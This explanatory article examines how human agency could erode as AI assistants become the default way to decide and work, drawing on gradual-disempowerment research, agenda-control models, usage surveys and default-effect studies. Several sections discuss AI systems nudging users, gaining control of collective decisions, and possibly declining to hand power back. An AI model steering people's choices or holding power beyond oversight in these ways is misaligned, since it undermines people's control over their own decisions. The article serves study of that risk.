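# Gradual loss of human agency as AI becomes the default way to decide, relate and work

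## What does it mean to lose agency to AI that works as intended?

The concern about losing human agency to artificial intelligence (AI) is that people will decide less for themselves as they hand more choices to AI systems, even if those systems work as intended. An assistant that gives sound advice and finishes every task on time could still leave its users with less say over their own lives if they stop making the judgments it can make for them. Whether this is happening, and how much of it would count as a loss, are open questions.

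The worry is older than computers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, traces it to Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that machines would come to control people as people control animals. It also cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people can no longer direct the machine they built to serve them. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks, have revived the worry.

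### The terms

Human agency is a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on their own beliefs and values. Someone who thinks over what she wants from the next twenty years and retrains as a nurse is exercising it. Sturgeon and colleagues use a similar definition, the capacity to "willfully shape" one's future by acting in one's environment. The word "willfully" is important, as they illustrate with an example from earlier work on agency. A spasm caused by Parkinson's disease moves the body, but no value of the person's drives the movement, so the person is not exercising agency.

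Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition of agency in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, an interview study by researchers at Google and the firm Gemic. They define it as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around one, and stress that tools and social surroundings are part of that ability. A person can gain agency under this definition without gaining it under the stricter one. Suppose an assistant finds a man a better-paid job within a week. He can now do more in the world, but whether he has shaped his future by his own values depends on whether he wanted that kind of job or took it because it was at the top of the list.

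A default is the option that takes effect if a person does not choose, like the ringtone on a new phone. A default interface is the system people use, by habit or by preset, to reach information, services, other people or their own tasks. A map app is the default interface to the roads for a driver who opens it before every trip, even those she knows by heart.

Delegation means handing a task or decision to someone or something else. Deference means adopting another's judgment instead of forming one's own. They often go together, but either can occur alone. A parent who sends a teenager to the shop with a written list delegates the errand but makes all the decisions about dinner. A customer who buys whatever bottle the wine merchant recommends defers to the merchant's judgment without delegating the purchase. Lock-in is a state in which leaving a system has become too difficult, even for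 people who would not choose it afresh. A family with ten years of messages and photographs in one chat app may stay even though none of them would pick it today.

People can lose agency over a decision in several ways, and one can happen without the others. They can lose the right to decide, as when a head office takes over purchasing from a branch manager who knows what her branch needs. Their ability to decide well can decline, as when a driver's eyesight fails but he keeps his licence and the right to choose when to overtake. They can also have less influence over which options are considered, even with full rights and good judgment, just as a well-informed voter may have had no say in who stands for election. Requiring a human to sign off on a decision protects the right to decide, but doesn't by itself protect that person's ability to decide well or influence over the options.

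### One hiring decision

This example is invented, but current AI assistants routinely do this kind of work. A manager at a delivery company needs a shift supervisor. She types two lines about the job, and the assistant returns a polished advertisement asking for five years of supervisory experience and familiarity with a particular inventory program. She mentioned neither requirement, but both sound reasonable, so she approves the text. A person with three years' experience who is good at calming new staff reads the advertisement and does not apply.

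In all, 240 people apply. The assistant ranks them against the job advertisement, and the manager glances at the top of the list, sees strong candidates and accepts the order. The assistant then summarizes the top five in a paragraph each. The summaries are accurate. One mentions a nine-month gap between jobs, and another leaves out an evening course in conflict mediation for brevity. The manager interviews all five and hires one. The assistant drafts 239 rejections, and she approves them in a batch. The woman ranked sixth learns that other candidates were a closer match, which is true according to the ranking, although nobody at the company has read her application.

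The manager still decides a lot. Nothing goes out without her approval, and she could have rewritten the advertisement, opened application number 112 or refused to send the letters. She learned things in the interviews that no summary contained, and the choice among the five was fully hers. She has the same right to decide as she had before the company bought the software. The common name for this arrangement is "a human in the loop", which means that a person must review or approve what an automated system does.

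The manager had less influence over the options, as some simple arithmetic can roughly show. If each yes-or-no answer halves the field, picking one person out of 240 takes about 7.9 answers (log₂ 240 ≈ 7.9), and picking one out of five takes about 2.3. The ranking therefore accounted for the other 5.6, or roughly 70% of the narrowing, before the manager compared anyone. This figure overstates her loss of influence in one respect, because many of the 240 were probably hopeless and any competent reader would have dropped them, but it also understates it by leaving out everyone the wording of the advertisement turned away.

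It is far from obvious that she became less able to decide well. On her own, she would have skimmed 240 applications over several tired evenings, and she might have chosen worse. But she cannot judge the ranking. To find out whether the thirtieth applicant was better than the fifth, she would have to read the thirtieth application, which is the work she handed over.

Managers left shortlists to recruiters and personnel departments long before AI, so the loss of agency, if there is one, cannot lie in delegation itself. It may lie in where the criteria came from. If the manager had thought about what the job needed and told the assistant to look for it, the software would have applied her judgment to more applicants than she could review herself, and her agency would have grown. Instead, she adopted "five years of experience" because it read well, so the shortlist rests on a standard that nobody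 at the company weighed. A log of her approvals would look the same in either case. Some philosophers speak of sourcehood, which Sturgeon and colleagues explain as the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions, though philosophical accounts of autonomy disagree about how much of this a person needs.

### Neither manipulation, malfunction nor takeover

Nobody is trying to deceive the manager, and the software works as intended. If the vendor had secretly sold places at the top of the list, that would be deliberate manipulation, and the remedy would be to expose and forbid it. A ranking that misread dates or credited people with diplomas they do not hold would be a system failure, which an engineer could repair. In a sudden AI takeover, the scenario that dominates films and a good part of the technical literature on AI risk, a system seizes control against people's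 will. Here the manager authorized every step and could go back to reading applications herself next Monday.

A related hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that humanity could lose influence over its economy, culture and states through incremental AI adoption. Situational disempowerment is the narrower case in which a person in a given situation forms false beliefs, makes inauthentic value judgments or acts against their own values.

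The phrase "works as intended" leaves open whose intention is meant. Sturgeon and colleagues point to social media feeds, which their operators tune to hold attention and which lead people to scroll for longer than they meant to. Such a feed works as its operator intended but fails its user, which makes it close to manipulation. The hiring case is harder to classify because the intentions agree. The manager wanted a good supervisor for less effort, the vendor wanted to sell her that, and she got it. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a summary of a large study at Google DeepMind, described a slower effect of the same kind. They wrote that assistants could over time influence the goals people pursue, through the information and advice they give and the actions they take. This can happen through regular use alone, even if no one has a bad motive.

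### How far AI has become a default interface

Regular use of AI is now very common. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company in September 2026, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) put the year's growth at 350 million.

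The two totals are not directly comparable. Someone who opened Gemini once in a month is a monthly user but may not be a weekly one, and many people use both products. It is also unclear who counts as a Gemini user. The programmer Willison (2026) wondered whether using Gemini inside Google Docs or Gmail counts, and guessed that the app figure covers only the phone apps and the Gemini website. If he is right, it excludes people who use Gemini only inside other products.

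What people use AI for bears more closely on agency than how many people use it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the most common uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, well ahead of making and analysing images and other media, at 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also sorts messages by intent. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting the system to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means voicing a view or feeling without wanting either. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, where asking is still the most common intent.

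United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes an older analysis of more than a million conversations, in which 49% of use was asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24%. Doing is almost by definition delegation, and people who ask can defer to the answer, but message counts don't distinguish trivial questions, such as how to boil an egg, from serious ones, such as whether to leave a husband. OpenAI's current data cover only accounts that individuals manage, so they probably understate business use.

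Survey data are less dramatic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Of those who never used them, roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The most common use was searching for information, at 42% of all adults, followed by tasks at work, at 38% of those with jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). One in ten adults had used a chatbot for emotional support. Among adults under 30, it was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

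All this shows that AI is widely used, but default use concerns what happens when people do not stop to choose. Presets can lead to default use, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure. Since about half of adults never use a chatbot, roughly one adult in ten, at minimum, reads AI-written answers only because they appear in ordinary searches.

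*Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes Google's AI summaries, its conversational "AI Mode" and ordinary search as turning into a single product. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a review of OpenAI's September launches, concludes that the company wants ChatGPT to become the operating system for work, with documents, slides and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) in one place. OpenAI's plan is weak evidence of how many offices will use ChatGPT this way.

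The other route to default use is habit, on which there is little quantitative data. Beacock and colleagues give more detail on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. Angela, an American with several jobs and little family support, asked a chatbot about her diet, her grief and her trouble at work, and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and made himself do it in his head. Teddy, a salesman, usually used ChatGPT but switched to a rival, DeepSeek, when ChatGPT got stuck on a problem, so he had a default without being locked in. Isaac, who works in the semiconductor industry in Singapore, also used AI often, so a count of users would not distinguish him from Angela, but he used it only to look things up and did not think it affected how he ran his life.

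AI assistants also haven't simply replaced older ways of finding things out. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years. He credited the company's investments in AI, so some of that growth comes from people encountering AI by default.

The daily users Beacock and colleagues interviewed most often reported a gain in agency, which is the most awkward finding for the whole concern. They felt more able to finish tasks, order their thoughts, handle their emotions and deal with other people. Many also worried about dependence but did not plan to change their habits. The sample was small and deliberately drawn from heavy users, and the interviews took place in 2025, before AI agents were widespread. The researchers caution that feeling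 more capable may not bring lasting skill or material benefit. The gains were also mostly personal, and few participants felt better able to influence the labour market, government or the technology itself.

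## How could people lose control of decisions if nothing goes wrong?

The manager who hired from an AI-ranked shortlist could have gone back to reading applications the next Monday, but a few years later she might no longer be able to. The argument that people could gradually lose agency in this way has five premises.

1. AI does a task more cheaply than a person, or better.
2. People and firms therefore delegate the task.
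3. The skills, staff and alternatives needed to do it without AI shrink.
4. Going back becomes costly, so people stay even if the system stops suiting them.
5. Whoever sets the system's behaviour gains influence over decisions that other people used to make.

No step requires a faulty system or a bad motive, but any step might not happen, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective rights to decide and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

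### What would support or refute each premise

Trials that set people and AI the same tasks can test whether AI is cheaper or better, provided they count the time people spend checking its work. The answer will vary by task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Hiring is closer to an open-ended task, since nobody finds out how the woman ranked sixth would have done. That makes it hard to show that the ranking is better than the manager's own reading, but the argument still works if the ranking is only cheaper.

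Usage figures show that people already hand over many small tasks. Company records could show whether they are handing over decisions too. If managers reorder the shortlist as often in their third year with the software as in their first, they are still deciding, and the premise about delegation is false for them. People may also hand some things over without choosing to, because default settings steer them.

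Skills, staff and alternatives can shrink separately. Testing people without the tool would reveal a loss of skill, counting trainee posts would reveal a loss of staff, and phoning a company would show whether a person still answers. The premise would be in doubt if people who had delegated a task for a year could still do it as well as before, which is a question for research on deskilling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which developed the hypothesis of that name, adds that the shrinking can start early, because firms and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over.

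Good AI could do more damage here than mediocre AI, according to MIT's summary of an economic model. People who learn things for themselves also add to the knowledge that everyone shares, and an AI that answers well removes their reason to learn. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model also has a tipping point, a level of shared knowledge that a community needs to stay above. Nobody has observed this, but the model shows that people's skills could shrink even if the software works perfectly.

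Outages show how hard it would be for a firm to go back to working without AI. If a firm loses its AI for a week and its staff work nearly as fast as before, it is not locked in. Firms that drop a system and rehire within a few months would also be evidence against lock-in. Customers who keep renewing a system they say they would not buy today would be evidence for it.

If the premise about influence is right, then when a vendor changes how its model behaves, many users' decisions will shift in the same direction without their noticing. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises the concern that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people made before. The premise would be weaker if there were real competition between systems that behave differently, or if users set their own criteria. The influence also need not go to anyone who wants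 it. In the hiring example, no one at the vendor or the delivery company came up with the requirement of five years' experience, yet it determined who applied.

Simulations suggest that people could lose control of decisions in this way. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), a simulated AI works out which action is most valuable and gives a simulated person a small nudge towards it. The AI does what it is supposed to do, but the person still ends up with far fewer options. When the AI was made to reject choices that would reduce the person's future agency, the person kept their options. These results depend on assumptions about how nudges change the value of actions, so they show only that such a loss is possible.

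### A worked example of lock-in

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman translates contracts, and a successful translation is worth 100 points to her, while a failed one is worth nothing. Working alone, she succeeds 90% of the time, but the effort takes away 10 points, so she can expect 90 − 10 = 80 points per contract. An AI succeeds 85% of the time and requires no effort from her, so she can expect 85 points by using it. She sensibly delegates, even though the AI is worse at the job than she is.

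Without practice, her own success rate falls to 70%. Later the AI's rate drops to 65%, perhaps because her clients start sending a type of contract it handles badly.

| Stage | Alone, at her current skill | With the AI | Alone, had she kept her skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She starts delegating | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Her skill has fallen | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| The AI has got worse | 60 | 65 | 80 |

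She stays with the AI because its 65% success rate is still better than the 60% she could now manage alone. When she began, her own rate was 80%, so she would have dropped any AI that fell below that, but now she will accept one as low as 60%. At every stage she took the better of her two options. A price rise would have the same effect as the fall in quality. The vendor could keep the AI at 85%, charge her the equivalent of 20 percentage points per contract, and still not lose her.

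The translator in the example is short-sighted because she compares only how each option would do on the next contract. Suppose her success rate recovers by two percentage points with each contract she translates herself. On her first three contracts, it would be 5, 3 and 1 points lower than if she had stayed with the AI. Her gains on the next three would make up for this, and she would do better on every contract after that. A patient translator would therefore relearn. If each contract restored only a fifth of a percentage point, she would need about fifty contracts to make up the losses, and she might reasonably decide not to relearn. So lock-in should be strongest where skill comes back slowly, or where practising means risking someone else's life, as in surgery.

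The translator is not necessarily worse off overall, either. She gained 5 points on every contract before the AI got worse, and she loses 15 on every one afterwards. If 300 contracts came before the drop, it would take 100 after it to cancel the gain. Competition would also help, because she could switch to a rival AI at 85%. Some users change vendors easily, as Teddy, the salesman, did when he moved to DeepSeek after ChatGPT got stuck. Switching would not bring back her skill, though, so she would still depend on AI.

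How far the translator's skill falls depends on assumed rates. *The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a simple model in which a person delegates a fraction *d* of a skill each day and practises a fraction *g*. If delegation removes a fraction *d* of her remaining ability and practice restores a fraction *g* of what she has lost, her ability settles at *g*/(*g* + *d*) of its peak. With 3% delegation and 1% practice, this is 25%. Doubling the practice raises it only to 40%. *The Comfort Trap* expresses more confidence in the direction of the change than in the rates, and this caution is right because the formula doesn't determine *d* for a real translator.

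### From one person to a society

One translator's lock-in affects few people besides her and her clients. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if most people and institutions delegated to AI. They start from the premise that the economy, culture and states now mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly, because people influence them in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit influence comes from these systems needing people to run. A dictator can cancel elections, but he still needs soldiers to follow his orders and farmers to grow food.

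Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more and is easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also makes their claim hard to test. Their closest comparison is the rentier state, where the government gets much of its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their people. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends at least somewhat less on taxes.

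Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI did that work, wages would fall and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They also reproduce a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. If the model is right, good pay today is weak evidence that the process has not begun.

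The paper supports the claim that the economy depends on people with a figure from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts. It says labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The official US series puts labour's share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). However, that series covers only the nonfarm business sector, while GDP also includes government, farming and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. The gap of about seven points therefore doesn't measure a fall in labour's share since the paper came out.

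It is fairer to compare the official labour share series with its own past, and the series has not been stable. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts its peak at 66.2% in late 1960 and most of its values since 2010 between 54% and 57%. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an economist who thinks that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The record low is therefore poor evidence that AI is disempowering workers, but the earlier decline does undermine the idea that the labour share was stable before AI. Phillips also finds that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five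 years, which suggests that the mechanism could work without AI.

In the argument about culture, ideas spread from person to person and compete for attention. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually ran out of people to carry it. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, companies trained later models on text that included those posts, and people found they could bring the character back in unrelated models with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, and people rather than AI systems did the posting.

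The same reasoning applies to states. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens, and one with automated police does not have to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, much as the hiring manager approved a job advertisement she had not written.

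Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to check another moves the problem somewhere else. For example, the state can tax rich companies to support people who have lost their jobs, but those people no longer supply the revenue on which the state depends. The government therefore gains economic power over them when they most need it to listen. The links between systems also carry harm as easily as help. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on replacing workers, and tobacco firms used their wealth in a similar way for decades. Losses in one area may thus reinforce losses in another. This account of incentives is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how strong the links are, and if they are weak, the effects could fade out before they reinforced each other.

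The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis of AI risk is similar, but it ends differently. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes her scenario as a build-up of less severe harms, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Her scenario requires many things to go wrong. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, people could lose control completely even if every system did what its owner asked, so it is the better guide to this section's question.

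### Three ways to lose a collective decision

In the RAND Corporation paper *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to describe such losses using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any member.

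A hypothetical bank has a credit committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Any three can approve a loan, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions, all of them human. AI can reduce the members' control in three ways.

- **Disenfranchisement** means that fewer people decide. The bank automates most of the work and cuts the committee to three members, so two people now settle what used to take three.
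- **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems join the deciding group. Two members retire and the bank gives their votes to software. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one of them is all human.
- **Agenda control** means that AI decides which options people see. All five members keep their votes, but software chooses which applications reach them. The count of coalitions on paper has not changed, yet no majority can approve a loan to someone whose application it never receives.

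The hiring manager's case was an example of agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people do not know about the options they were never shown.

Older voting theory explains why control of the agenda can matter more than a vote. Suppose three directors must choose a site for a new branch. Anna prefers the airport, then the bridge, then the centre. Ben prefers the bridge, then the centre, then the airport. Carla prefers the centre, then the airport, then the bridge. A majority therefore prefers the airport to the bridge, the bridge to the centre, and the centre to the airport. If they compare two sites at a time and each director votes for the one they prefer, whoever sets the order of votes picks the winner. If the first vote is between the bridge and the centre, the bridge wins and then loses to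 the airport. If it is between the airport and the bridge, the airport wins and then loses to the centre.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general result. Its agenda setter has no vote but can choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. If the voters' preferences meet certain conditions and there are enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy, even though everyone knows what everyone else wants. But she is pursuing an aim, and a program that ranks applicants by how closely they match a job advertisement has none unless its vendor gives it one. The theorem therefore shows how much power the position offers, but not whether anyone is using it.

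Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three generals who jointly run a country would meet that definition, so it also matters who the members are. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not escape this state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. The first reason applies only once AI systems hold power, so it cannot explain how they would get it. The other two are the premises about shrinking skills and the expense of going back, and they would matter long before any end state.

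### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection is that people in these accounts hardly react. He writes that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which a trend provokes a response that slows or reverses it. He expects conflict because disruptive technology has repeatedly produced it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than weavers did.

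He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and have different welfare systems, so the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe looks less likely than different paths in different places. And if enough people believe that AI is about to take control of society, they may act in time to prevent it. Jedlička calls such a break from the expected path a "social singularity".

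Kulveit and colleagues do say something about resistance. They ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and they answer that competition works against those who hold back. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that does without AI falls behind its rivals. A better reply to Jedlička is that resistance needs leverage. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. The screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios could not make shows without them, but a strike by people whose work a machine already does would do the employer little harm. If skills and staff shrink first, protest comes too late to have much force. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time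 before any revolt.

Whether protest comes in time probably depends on how visible the loss is. Jedlička draws on reactance theory, which says that people push back when they feel someone is threatening a freedom they value. Losing a job to AI is easy to see, and it gives people a grievance and allies. The hiring manager has no grievance, and neither does the translator until the AI gets worse. Most of the heavy users in the Google and Gemic interviews felt that AI had given them more agency. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong against forecasts about whole economies and states, but much weaker against forecasts of a slow change in who makes everyday decisions.

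### Would it happen slowly enough to correct?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise a different doubt, about speed. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society are limited by how fast people and organizations change. They criticize both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are. Even if AI finds new drugs quickly, for instance, clinical trials still take years, and someone has to work out which of the delays protect patients. The argument extends *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

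If they are right, firms will delegate important decisions more slowly than the technology allows. That would give schools time to notice a loss of skill and regulators time to require alternatives. Their view is a serious problem for any version of the argument that depends on rapid delegation.

But the argument holds even if change is slow. Slow change is harder to notice, and a translator who loses her skill over ten years will find it just as hard to work without AI as one who loses it in two. The obstacles to adoption also protect some decisions much better than others. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it changes how it treats patients. A person who wants to ask a chatbot whether to leave her job needs only a phone, and more than a billion people use one of the leading assistants. Finally, many of the bottlenecks are people, such as officials who want a second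 opinion and managers who like to read the file themselves. A firm under pressure sees them as costs, and one use of AI is to replace them. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, not remove them, but a programme to cut unnecessary delays would have to distinguish a useless signature from one that keeps somebody in charge.

### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, including loss of human agency. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise. Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years. The top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization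 and false information.

However, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. With such steps, only five risks stayed above 10%, and loss of agency was not one of them, so the panel's estimate for it lies between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy.

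Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The five-year limit is a greater problem for a gradual process. Someone who expected people to lose most of their say over the next forty years, but with little visible damage before 2030, could still give loss of agency a low score. Two of the risks that did reach the top five are also close to premises of the argument. Competitive dynamics covers races between AI developers and between states, and that pressure could also speed up delegation. Power centralization is a possible result if a few companies set the behaviour of systems that everyone uses.

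## How strongly do default options steer people, and for how long?

Some people use AI only because someone else has made it their default, so whether people delegate to AI depends partly on how strongly defaults steer them. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect of defaults for more than twenty years, but mostly in pensions, organ donation and shopping, and hardly at all in AI.

### Why people leave a preset alone

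Suppose a woman buys a phone that opens one company's assistant when she holds the side button, and she never changes the setting. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons people keep defaults: ease, endorsement and endowment. She may be saving effort, because the setting is four menus deep (ease). She may take the preset as the manufacturer's recommendation (endorsement). Or she may already think of the assistant as hers, so that replacing it feels like a loss, which people tend to weigh more heavily than an equal gain (endowment).

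The reason people keep a default matters for agency. A customer who keeps it because she takes it as a recommendation is deferring to the company, but she may have judged that the company deserves it. Some people do seem to make that judgment, since one study cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them. A customer who keeps the default because the menus are too much effort hasn't made any judgment. Moving the setting to the front page would help her, but it wouldn't help someone who believes the preset assistant is the best available.

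### Organ donors and pension savers

In the best-known experiment, in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. People with no default chose much as they did when donating was the default, so the opt-in form kept many people from becoming donors who would otherwise have chosen to.

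The gap between real countries is even wider. According to Jachimowicz and colleagues, the percentage of people registered as organ donors is in the high nineties where they must opt out and in the tens where they must opt in. But registration doesn't always lead to a transplant, because families and hospitals also have a say. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out systems raised actual donations by only about 16%.

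Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed its retirement plan in April 1998. Until then, new employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled them automatically, at 3% of pay in a low-risk fund, unless they opted out. By the middle of 1999, 86% of those hired after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had more time to join. Most of the automatically enrolled employees who stayed in the plan kept the 3% rate and the fund, a combination almost nobody had picked when employees had to choose for themselves.

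A preset can thus determine the content of a decision as well as whether it happens. Some of those employees would probably have saved more than 3% if they had filled in the form. Likewise, "five years of experience" stayed in the hiring manager's advertisement because she didn't change it.

### The average effect and the spread around it

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person under an opt-out default ranks above about 75% of people under an opt-in one. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points, enough to turn a 40% minority into a majority. For comparison, another review found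 an effect of *d* = 0.23 for healthy-eating measures such as smaller plates and nutrition labels.

The effect of defaults varies very widely. In 46 of the 58 results, the default clearly steered people toward the option it was meant to promote. In ten, the effect was too close to zero to tell which way it went, and in two, the default put people off that option. Chance differences in who took part explain only about 2% of this variation, so a company that sets a default can't tell from the average how its own customers will respond.

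To see which causes mattered, two trained coders rated how much each study's design involved effort, an implied recommendation, and a sense of already having the default option. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects. Effort made no detectable difference, but that may be because it hardly varied between the studies. It varies more in practice. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. None of the 58 comparisons included a requirement like that.

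Defaults also had larger effects on consumer choices, and smaller effects on environmental ones, than on other choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their consumer preferences less firmly. If they are right, and if most people have no strong view about which AI assistant they use, defaults should be effective at steering that choice.

### Has publication bias inflated the numbers?

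Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. Researchers have debated whether this is true of nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or prices. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on all kinds of nudges and got an average *d* of 0.43. Two other teams then corrected the same data for publication bias. Szászi and colleagues got −0.01. Maier and colleagues, whose title includes "No evidence for nudging", got 0.04.

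Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, explain that the data look suspicious because the published effects stop abruptly at about zero, as if the unfavourable ones were missing, and a few very large effects pull up the average. Nearly two-thirds of the effects are smaller than the average.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 reanalysis from Replication Index, disputes the corrections, which assume that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero fits only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. But the same data could arise if most nudges do very little, some do a lot and few backfire. The data alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Even in the two corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction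 have average effects of 0.44 and 0.26.

The reanalysis is right that some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. It is less convincing as a defence of the literature, because missing negative results are what selective publication would produce. The dispute is also of little help in judging defaults, because the averages combine them with very different measures, such as serving bigger portions in a cafeteria.

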